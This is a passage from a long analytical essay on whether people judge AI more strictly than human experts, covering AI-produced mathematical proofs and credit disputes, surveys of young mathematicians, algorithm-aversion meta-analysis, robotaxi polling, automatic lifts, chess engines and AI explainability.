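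Mathematicians would also criticize a colleague who used other people's ideas without citing them, so this complaint applies the ordinary standard. The dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes result is similar. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model. Rivals have argued over credit for centuries, and mathematicians would be just as angry if a university team had done what Buckmaster alleges. Buckmaster also relied heavily on AI, so he cannot have been objecting to machines doing mathematics.

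A much smaller project offers a similar example. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes being overtaken by a man named Aluna, who used an OpenAI model and a computing cluster. The model's method would have taken the mathematician's team months to develop, and the computation took 43 hours. Aluna then invited the team to write a joint paper, and the mathematician praised Aluna's conduct.

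Some of the demands on OpenAI correspond less clearly to ordinary practice. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, Henry Wilton objected that OpenAI had not named the papers' authors, submitted the papers to journals, or disclosed how it chose the problems or how often it failed.

Mathematicians have accepted anonymity before. In 2012 the *Annals* published a paper by "D. H. J. Polymath", a pseudonym for a large online collaboration. Mathematicians also accepted Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he never submitted to a journal. He posted it online in 2002 and 2003 in terse papers and left others to fill in the details. He was offered a Fields Medal and the Clay Institute's $1 million, and declined both. But anyone could look up who had taken part in Polymath, and Perelman lectured on his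 proof and answered questions. Mathematicians also had only one result of his to work through, not several hundred.

Mathematicians do not usually list the problems they failed to solve either, but this difference in treatment is easier to justify. Failed attempts do not make a theorem less true, but OpenAI's results also advertise its models, and a buyer cannot judge a model from its successes alone. People would also want to know the number of failures at a tutoring firm that boasted about its best students.

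### Announcements before review

The Leiden working group complained that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can examine them. Alpöge's announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock market listing. According to 虎嗅网, he admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive.

Human mathematicians also announce results early. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in lectures in June 1993, and the news made the front pages. Reviewers then found a gap, which he repaired the following year with Richard Taylor. Hales announced his proof seven years before the *Annals* published any of it. The University of Illinois mathematics department advertised Appel and Haken's result by stamping "Four colors suffice" on its mail.

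Announcing a result early is in one way safer with a formal proof than it was for Wiles, because the usual danger is a gap in the proof. But a program that checks logic does not check citations, and it cannot judge whether a result matters or explain it, while reviewers do all three. The Clay Institute requires formal publication and at least two years of scrutiny before it pays a prize, and this rule applies to AI as it did to Perelman.

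A more specific problem is that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay by a mathematician critical of AI, describes users who post important counterexamples on social media without writing a paper, leaving mathematicians to "pick up the pieces". An institute of 500 prolific human mathematicians would cause the same trouble if it released hundreds of papers in a day without explaining any of them, though no such institute has ever existed.

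The Leiden group also asked professional bodies to hold automated results to standards that address their particular risks, for instance by requiring a human description of the central arguments. The group justified this extra demand on AI by pointing out that AI can produce wrong arguments that look right. That reason is much weaker once a result has a formal proof, so the demand must then rest on the value of understanding.

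### Young mathematicians and their careers

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the US, for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). The three MIT doctoral students had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The table combines results from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). Percentages are of those who answered each question.

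| Question | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% lower | 10% higher |
| Using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The respondents used AI even though they disliked it. Among those who described their use, 85% used it to search the literature, 68% to look for errors, and 13% had used it to generate complete proofs. DeepTech reports that about 17% of the 268 paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, mostly because they feared falling behind. Some had stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague gave the problem to an AI. One described a visitor who learned about a problem the respondent's group was working on and later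 came back with an AI's proof.

The survey was voluntary, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone also replied before the October release, whose results would have worried them most. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of the share of all young mathematicians who feel this way, but they show that many who use AI every week resent what it is doing to their field.

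Just over 76% said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. People also hate losing a problem to a human rival, so this figure could suggest a double standard only if we knew how many would be unhappy to lose the problem to a person. Human competition also damages careers. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that after Soviet mathematicians emigrated in the early 1990s, Americans working on the same topics published less and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions. A young mathematician who objects to AI because it may cost them a job could object to a wave of brilliant newcomers for the same reason. Like the radiologist's complaint in the last section, this one is about the person's own livelihood and gives nobody a reason to doubt the theorems.

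The medallists who protested have some of the safest jobs in the profession, so fear for their jobs cannot explain their objections. They may still have a personal stake, since much of their prestige comes from solving problems that AI can now solve. But they wrote mostly about students, who traditionally learn by working on problems that are hard but within reach. In the *Proofs and Prompts* collection, Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

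According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), a mathematician named Weinreich has called on departments to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and to value AI-free papers more highly in promotion decisions. Two papers with the same theorem would then earn different credit depending on whether a person or an AI had found it. This is a double standard for judging theorems, but it makes more sense for judging candidates, because a department wants to know what the person can do. *Math after AI* also raises the practical problem of whether an "AI-free" paper could cite results that AI had helped to prove.

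Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest judging candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations, and relying less on papers as decisive evidence of ability. This would test understanding directly, and departments would not need to find out who had used AI.

### Did the profession always reward getting there first?

Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, accuses his colleagues of inconsistency. He writes that they talk as if mathematics had been about shared understanding until companies arrived, though they have always most valued a proof that nobody had found before. By his account, mathematicians are applauded for explaining a proof but hired for finishing one first, and nobody writes a grant proposal promising a clearer proof of a known theorem. They lie awake worrying that a rival will beat them, not that a reader will fail to understand them.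 In his view, AI companies have taken this culture to its extreme, and mathematicians are disgusted to see it so clearly.

M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), agrees with the 25 Fields medallists that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities judge postdocs by their publication lists. He argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He also finds it naive to complain that corporations have commercial goals. In his view, the medallists wasted a chance to push for changes in how the profession rewards people.

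Much of Zibrowius's evidence is anecdotal, but his points about jobs and grants are hard to dispute. He is less convincing when he cites the Leiden group's statement that results belong to specific authors who take credit and responsibility for them, because that principle is as much about who must answer for an error as about who proved a result first.

Institutions can also reward something other than what their members value, because they reward what they can count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten theorems that humans prove come with an idea other mathematicians can use. A department that wants ideas can then sensibly count theorems. If only three in ten theorems from AI come with a usable idea, counting becomes a bad measure and the department should stop. It would still be applying the same standard as before, which is whether the work produces usable ideas.

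This defence has two conditions. Mathematicians must give AI full credit when its proofs contain ideas, as some seem to. Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's October solutions, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Mathematicians must also stop rewarding people for being first with a proof that teaches nobody anything. Sanderson, Etingof and Gerovitch accept the second condition, but on this point the medallists' declaration says only that the profession will have to adapt, so Doğan's criticism stands.

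### Can a proof be too long for anyone to understand?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who also replied to the medallists, thinks that their objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians already rely on proofs that no individual can fully absorb, such as the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, which fills thousands of pages written by many people over decades. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they have not digested. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great skill but can now be done with a satellite receiver. In his view, if machines can solve such problems, the problems never needed exceptional human ingenuity.

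De Toffoli and Duede reject this in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and shareable, because its special power is to give people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since in principle they can check the proof themselves. They concede that human proofs are often incomplete and have small mistakes. Mathematicians have usually defended such proofs by saying that someone could turn them into formal ones, which treats formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI formalizations should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal.

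The idea behind the definition of proof that excludes AI's best result is much older than that result, although publishing the definition within days of it invites the suspicion that mathematicians changed their standard in response. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people can look it over and take it in, and that the proof of the four colour theorem was not surveyable. The definition also has little effect on what mathematicians believe, since the Riemann hypothesis is equally true whether we call the Lean code a proof or something else.

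The classification of finite simple groups is a good test, because humans wrote it. On a strict reading, it fails the requirement that one person could check the whole proof. But somebody understood each part, and mathematicians regarded its length and obscurity as faults. A few specialists have spent decades writing a shorter and clearer version, partly for fear that the expertise would die with the people who had it. So mathematicians held their colleagues' work to the same standard that De Toffoli and Duede apply to AI's. By contrast, perhaps nobody yet understands any large part of the Riemann proof, though that could change as people or AI systems rewrite it.

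Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, goes further and holds that mathematics is by definition a human practice. He argues against the idea that only truth matters, which would imply that society should divide its mathematical budget among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how many truths each can produce. His objection concerns who does the work, so clearer writing, proper citation or careful review would not answer it. It resembles the wish to see human athletes race, and it is a reason to keep funding mathematicians but not to think less of an AI-proved theorem.

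In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, disagrees with the other medallists about what mathematicians want. He agrees that the field is in crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve, as he did when he attempted Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. But he thinks that mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand mathematics to those who mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. He had described this spectrum in an essay 25 years earlier, so he did not invent it to defend AI. He worried that the letter would imply that many mathematicians, himself included, had the wrong temperament.

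Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of others, but has never paid him. He also says that AI's success has removed a main reason for his own research group, which had been trying to teach computers to prove theorems the way people do. If he is right about the spectrum, mathematicians can judge the same AI proof differently without being inconsistent. For example, people who mainly wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true got their answer in November 2026, but there is still no explanation for those who wanted to know why it is true.

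## Does acceptance of automated expertise grow over time?

After 50 years, almost no mathematicians doubt that the computer proof of the four colour theorem is correct, though some still complain that it explains little. Patients, clients and passengers have had far less time to get used to AI. Researchers can check whether these groups are becoming more willing to accept it by comparing experiments from different years or by repeating poll questions.

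### Two decades of experiments

In *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from experiments published between 2002 and 2023, with 76,142 participants. They found a small average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). Their analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks this preference down by period and by type of response: judgements, such as how competent the AI seems; feelings, such as liking or unease; and behaviour, meaning what people did or said they would do.

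| Period | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010 to 2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Aversion stayed at around −0.4 through the 2010s and then shrank to about a third of that. In the latest period, people judged AI to be as good as a human but still felt slightly worse about it and were slightly less inclined to use it. This would fit a double standard if the same people had given all three answers. But the estimates come from different studies, so the pattern may only mean that some researchers asked about competence and others about harder choices.

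Changes in what researchers studied could also produce a trend. The sample has 14 effect sizes from before 2010 and 300 from 2020 or later. Aversion averaged −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and 0.01 when it was a non-expert. It averaged −0.28 for AI that worked largely on its own and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. If later researchers more often studied AI assistants, or compared AI with lay people, the average would shrink even if nobody had changed their mind. *Descriptive Statistics* cannot rule this out because it considers these factors one at a time.

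According to *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's university, Esade, resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The data can hardly show this, because the newest studies in the pool are from 2023 and few of them can have recruited people who had used ChatGPT. Whatever reduced aversion around 2020 probably started before chatbots were popular.

Zehnle and colleagues also report that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, which would mean that laboratory work exaggerates it. However, no single feature of realistic studies strongly supports this. Aversion was −0.16 in studies where participants had something to gain or lose by their choice and −0.22 in the others, and it was −0.14 where researchers measured actual behaviour and −0.23 where they did not. Neither difference is statistically reliable. Aversion was slightly stronger in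 field settings (−0.25 against −0.21), but only 21 of the 440 effect sizes came from the field.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Pooled experiments cannot follow one population as it gets used to one machine. Polls about driverless taxis, or robotaxis, come closer because pollsters have questioned people before and after the cars arrived. The cars have replaced human drivers in a task where mistakes can kill.

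*Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls of San Francisco voters by GrowSF, a local advocacy group. In September 2023, 44% supported letting driverless cars carry passengers in the city and 51% opposed it. In July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. The 2025 poll of 802 voters had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the change.

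The timing of the first poll may explain part of the rise. In August 2023, over the objections of city officials, state regulators let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, charge for rides at any hour. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis. Voters in 2023 were judging two companies during a public dispute, but by 2025 they were mostly judging Waymo, so some of the rise may reflect the departure of the weaker operator.

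GrowSF interprets the fall in strong opposition as critics changing their minds, but its evidence comes from two separate samples, which cannot show whether any individual did so. GrowSF is also an advocacy group that welcomed the result, so an outside check is useful. A 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, described in an article that Mass Transit republished, found that 42% thought self-driving cars were "a good thing", 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.

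The Chronicle's 42% and GrowSF's 67% are not directly comparable, because only the Chronicle offered a middle answer. In both polls, people with a favourable view outnumbered those with an unfavourable one by about 2.3 to 1. The Chronicle's figure would match GrowSF's if nearly two-thirds of the people with mixed feelings would, when pressed, allow the cars to operate. So the independent poll supports the finding that most San Franciscans accept robotaxis, but suggests that much of this acceptance is lukewarm.

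### The rest of the country

People view robotaxis less favorably where the cars are not yet in service. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) describes a January 2026 survey of more than 3,000 US consumers, in which 52% of those living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% of those elsewhere. In Denver, where Waymo planned to open to the public by the end of 2026, an August poll of 400 likely voters found that 58% of those who had not ridden in a robotaxi were unlikely to, and 32% were likely to, according to Axios' *Poll*. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that people there would let Waymo test its cars only with a human driver behind the wheel.

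National surveys suggest that acceptance does not simply grow with time. Several organisations have asked Americans the same questions about self-driving cars for years, and most of the answers have hardly changed. James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports Gallup's results. CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) covers the yearly survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club. Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* summarizes an index of confidence in automated vehicles from the market research firm J.D. Power. The polling company YouGov asked about enthusiasm in *Driverless Cars* (2025) and again in *Driverless Cars* (2026).

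| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Roads would be safest if every car were driverless (Gallup) | 18% (2018) | 13% (October 2025) |
| Would own or lease a driverless car (Gallup) | 19% (2018) | 19% (October 2025) |
| Would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them (AAA) | 9% (2024) | 13% (2025) |
| Confidence index, out of 100 (J.D. Power) | 37 (2023) | 39 (2026) |
| Enthusiastic about driverless cars (YouGov) | 25% (September 2025) | 32% (May 2026) |

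YouGov's seven-point rise is slightly more than its margins of error can explain, so enthusiasm may have begun to grow. Over the longer period, though, Gallup found that the share of people who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% in 2018 to 58% in 2025. J.D. Power found that the share of respondents who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while its confidence index stayed at 39.

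The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that over those years drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, but less comfortable with robotaxis and with driverless cars of their own. Acceptance of the same kind of technology can therefore grow over time for some uses while falling for others.

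### Performance, use, news and self-selection

Four things might explain why opinion changed in San Francisco but not in the country as a whole. Robotaxis got better, people there used them, the news about them changed, and the people who tried them first were already keen.

Driverless cars do seem to be safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied Waymo's record in four cities. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) explains that the institute compared the companies' incident reports with official crash data, counting only collisions to which police would normally respond. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes, which makes it about three times as safe on this measure. That is still less than the four to five times that Liu's Chinese respondents demanded, though they were judging deaths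 rather than crashes. It is too early to compare deaths. Waymo's own research covers 220 million driverless miles, and human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over that distance, since Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 7% of Americans thought a driverless car was safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person, and 65% thought the opposite. In San Francisco, by contrast, safety was the reason robotaxi supporters gave most often when GrowSF polled them. About 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, and another 16% said they were safer than ride-sharing services. Friis and Riley's survey on automating occupations suggested that many objections would fade as performance improved. The robotaxi polls suggest that people also have to know about the improvement and believe it.

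People could come to trust automated expertise by using it. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in early 2026, about 7% of whom had ridden in a self-driving car. Nearly 72% of the riders would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a similar gap from a Pew Research Center survey. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not.

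Self-selection could explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, even if riding changed nobody's mind. Out of every 100 adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey, roughly 5 had ridden and were comfortable, 2 had ridden and were not comfortable, 20 had not ridden but were comfortable, and 73 had not ridden and were not comfortable. If people's feelings were fixed beforehand, the gap would appear as long as a fifth of the comfortable people had taken a ride and only 1 in 37 of the rest had. That is quite plausible, since few people pay for a ride that frightens them.

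There is other evidence that early riders are unusual. People with a graduate degree were almost six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education or a two-year degree. YipitData, a firm that analyses shopping receipts, found that people who took up Waymo averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips in the first half of 2025, compared with 12.9 for Uber riders in the same cities who never used Waymo. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) found in US surveys from 2018 and 2020 that people who used ride-hailing apps were more positive about autonomous vehicles, perhaps because they were used to letting somebody else drive.

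Even if riding caused the entire 51-point gap, so few people have ridden that national comfort would have risen by less than 4 points. Flat national polls are therefore not evidence that riding fails to make people more comfortable. Riding alone probably doesn't explain the 23-point rise in San Francisco either, since about 45% of the city's voters would have had to take their first ride between the two polls. Sharing the streets with the cars every day and hearing about them from friends may also have contributed. Availability doesn't guarantee wide use, however. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo also operates, only about 5% of residents had taken a driverless ride in the past year, compared with 28% who had used Uber or a similar app, LAist reports.

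Bad news seems to matter most where people have little experience of their own. In January 2018, fear of self-driving cars was easing (Korosec, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). That March, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in California while using Autopilot. The share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle then rose from 63% to 73% (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). It had fallen to 55% by 2022 but was back up to 68% a year later (Automotive Fleet, 2023). AAA said it had not expected the second rise, and nobody has tied it to a particular event.

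Hundreds of Waymos stopped at junctions in San Francisco in December 2025 because a power cut had put out the traffic lights, and in 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in Texas. The Chronicle still found more than twice as many people in favour of robotaxis as against them. Unlike somebody in a city without robotaxis, a resident who sees dozens of uneventful trips a day can weigh them against a viral video.

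The best test of these explanations would be to survey the same people before and after a robotaxi service opens, both in that city and in a similar one without robotaxis. The Denver poll could serve as the first half of such a study if the pollsters survey the same voters again.

Some reluctance would probably remain whatever the evidence. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 US survey in which many people were unwilling to use robotaxis even assuming they were completely safe. About three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take control of the car if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in the cars trusted them more than people who had not, but were just as likely to want both.

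### Repeated experience in experiments

Experimenters can remove self-selection by randomly assigning people to advisers. Most experiments on algorithm aversion measure a single encounter, but a few have followed people for longer.

In *A Longitudinal Approach for Understanding Algorithm Use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days with advice from either a human or an algorithm. The advice was either accurate or inaccurate. People used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human. This difference was large in the first days, then faded as reactions to the two sources levelled off.

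In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), people repeatedly forecast share prices, with prompt feedback and money at stake. They relied on the algorithm more as they learned that it outperformed them. This seems to contradict the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, where watching a model forecast made people less willing to use it. But those participants chose once for all ten paid forecasts, so they could not change their choice after seeing the results.

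Experience can teach people that an algorithm is better only if they see enough results, and expert work rarely provides them. Suppose that an AI reads 95% of scans correctly and a radiologist 90%. If someone saw *n* results from each, the margin of error on the difference would be about

1.96 × √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / *n*)

The margin shrinks to 5 points, the size of the real difference, only when *n* is about 210. A hospital could collect that much evidence in weeks, but a patient who has one scan a year never will, and may not learn whether a given reading was right. Patients who become comfortable with an AI after a few uses have mostly learned that nothing alarming happened, which is also how they come to trust most doctors.

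### More use and more worry

Doctors' use of AI has risen much faster than their enthusiasm for it. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of US physicians who used AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, while the share who were more enthusiastic than concerned rose only from 30% to 35%. Lawyers were slower to start. In American Bar Association surveys, the share using AI rose from 11% to 30% over the same period. Much of this use was paperwork, research and drafting, so it is weak evidence of whether professionals would accept an AI's judgement in place of their own. Wider use also did not remove the stigma among physicians that Haiyang Yang's 2025 experiment found.

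In December 2022, Pew found that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their own healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. By February 2026, 20% were using chatbots to get medical advice, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The two questions differ too much to form a trend, and one person could sincerely answer yes to both. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight is comparing it with having no advice until morning, while the same person in a clinic compares the AI with the doctor in the room.

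Pew Research Center has asked about AI in general nearly every year since 2021, specifically whether its growing use in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The first two columns of figures below come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and the last from Gottfried and colleagues.

| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | More concerned than excited, under 30 | Have used ChatGPT, all adults |
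|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | no survey |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 44% |

Pew reworded the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last difference in that column may be slightly too large or too small. Among all adults, concern jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed level since, while the share who have used ChatGPT has more than doubled. Wider use has neither reassured the public nor alarmed it further.

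The idea that familiarity brings acceptance is harder to support among adults under 30, who use chatbots the most but whose concern about AI rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026. Jobs may be part of the reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, a bigger increase than in any other age group. Finding chatbots useful every day can lead people to expect that employers will find them useful too.

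Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show the opposite trend. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, and was still 31% in 2025. Gallup asked about the balance of harm and good, while Pew asked about feelings. A person can be more worried than excited about something they expect to do as much good as harm, so whether public opinion of AI seems to be improving or worsening depends on the question.

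People also separate their own experience from the effect on everyone else. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. The same split appears with robotaxis. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reported in October 2026 that Americans' impression of Waymo had declined during the year while their willingness to consider using it had grown. More people may come to rely on automated expertise without thinking better of it.

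### Lifts without operators

The self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton told the Chronicle that "people used to be very scared of elevators", and expects fear of robotaxis to disappear in the same way. Like taxis, elevators once had human operators, who controlled the speed, lined the floor up with the landing and worked the doors.

*Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Steve Henn, NPR, 2015), which draws on the lift historian Lee Gray, describes the slow acceptance of lifts without operators. Such lifts existed by 1900, but people who stepped into one and found no operator tended to walk out. In September 1945, a strike by lift operators and other building workers in New York kept about 1.5 million people from work. Building owners then pressed for automatic lifts. Manufacturers advertised them as safe enough for children and grandmothers, and fitted them with recorded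 voices, telephones and a large red stop button. Passengers came to accept them during the 1950s.

The fifty-year delay in adopting automatic lifts reflected the limits of the technology as well as public fear. Residents of small apartment buildings had already been using push-button lifts for decades. But early automatic systems answered one call at a time, which was too slow for the morning rush in an office tower, and manufacturers worked out how to coordinate several busy lifts only around 1950. Owners also had a strong reason to stop paying operators, whether or not passengers liked the result.

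A lift's stop button gives passengers a little control that they will almost never use. It resembles the small adjustments that made Dietvorst's participants willing to use an imperfect algorithm. Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted the same kind of control over driverless cars.

Lift operators' concern about losing their jobs was justified, but passengers accepted automatic lifts anyway. The economist James Bessen (2016) found that, of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, only lift operator had since disappeared mainly because of automation. The comparison with medicine or law is limited, though, because anyone can tell whether a lift has reached the right floor, but a patient cannot tell whether a diagnosis is correct.

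### Chess computers

Chess is closer to expert work, since a grandmaster trains for years to judge a position. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. One of its moves in the second game surprised Kasparov so much that he suspected a human had intervened and demanded to see the machine's records. In his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), he went back over the match with modern programs and came to think less of both his own play and Deep Blue's, but more of the team that had built it.

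Chess programs on an ordinary phone now play better than any human, and professional players accept their assessments almost without question. Professionals use the programs to prepare openings, and broadcasters show a program's assessment beside the board so that viewers can see who is winning.

Several things made it easy for chess players to accept programs' expertise. A player who doubts a program's move can play out the position against it repeatedly until the losses convince them. Patients don't get this much feedback. The programs are also cheap and available to both sides. And they did not take the players' jobs, because chess audiences, like those at races, pay to watch people compete. Matches between programs attract only a small following of enthusiasts.

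Chess players have fully accepted computers' judgement of moves but hardly accept their participation in games. A grandmaster can study by checking moves with a program after a game, but doing so during the game is cheating, and tournament organisers search players for hidden devices.

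## When is a stricter standard for AI justified?

When a hospital, court or legislature asks more of an AI than of a human expert, the reason is often unclear. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for most of a decade about which reasons justify a stricter standard. Much of the argument began with the complaint that nobody can see how an AI reaches its decisions.

### Must an AI explain itself better than a person does?

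A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal weights, and even its designers usually cannot explain how those weights produced a particular answer. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that nobody should deploy an AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this could delay some uses, and that in areas such as medicine and law regulators might have to require more transparent systems at the expense of accuracy.

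In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) called it a double standard to require AI to give the true reasons for its decisions, because human experts cannot do so either. They quote a researcher who thinks a well-groomed applicant is more likely than a dishevelled one to get a loan from a human credit checker. The checker would give some other reason for the decision, and might sincerely believe it. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people did not notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

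Zerilli's team support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind people give each other. If Mary spends a quiet Saturday at home, we explain it by her wish to save for a house, not by the activity of her neurons. Likewise, an AI that refuses a loan should report which factors counted and what would have changed the result, since a description of its inner workings would not help the applicant.

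Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, replied with the case of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An explanation based on reasons would say that the plane's stabilising software "believed" the nose was too high and pushed it down. That is true, but to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that people are more responsible for what software does because they can redesign it, whereas they can't redesign a brain. Finally, they doubt that every AI has reasons in the human sense. An image classifier may depend on an arithmetic combination of pixel values that no word describes, and a plain-language approximation of it may be wrong.

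These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a refused applicant and a crash investigator need different things. Investigators don't stop at a pilot's stated reasons either. They also check sleep, blood tests and training records. If the standard is to get as much useful explanation as possible with reasonable effort, it is the same for pilots and programs, but it yields more from a program because engineers can rerun it and take it apart.

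The European Union's highest court came close to Zerilli's view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula would not be enough.

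### Accuracy before explanation

Patients may care more about whether a diagnosis is right than about the doctor's reasons for it. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that where medicine does not understand the underlying causes, accuracy should come before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system doctors can interpret misses 8 cancers in 100 and an opaque one misses 5. Choosing the interpretable system for its explanations would leave three more cancers in every 100 undiagnosed.

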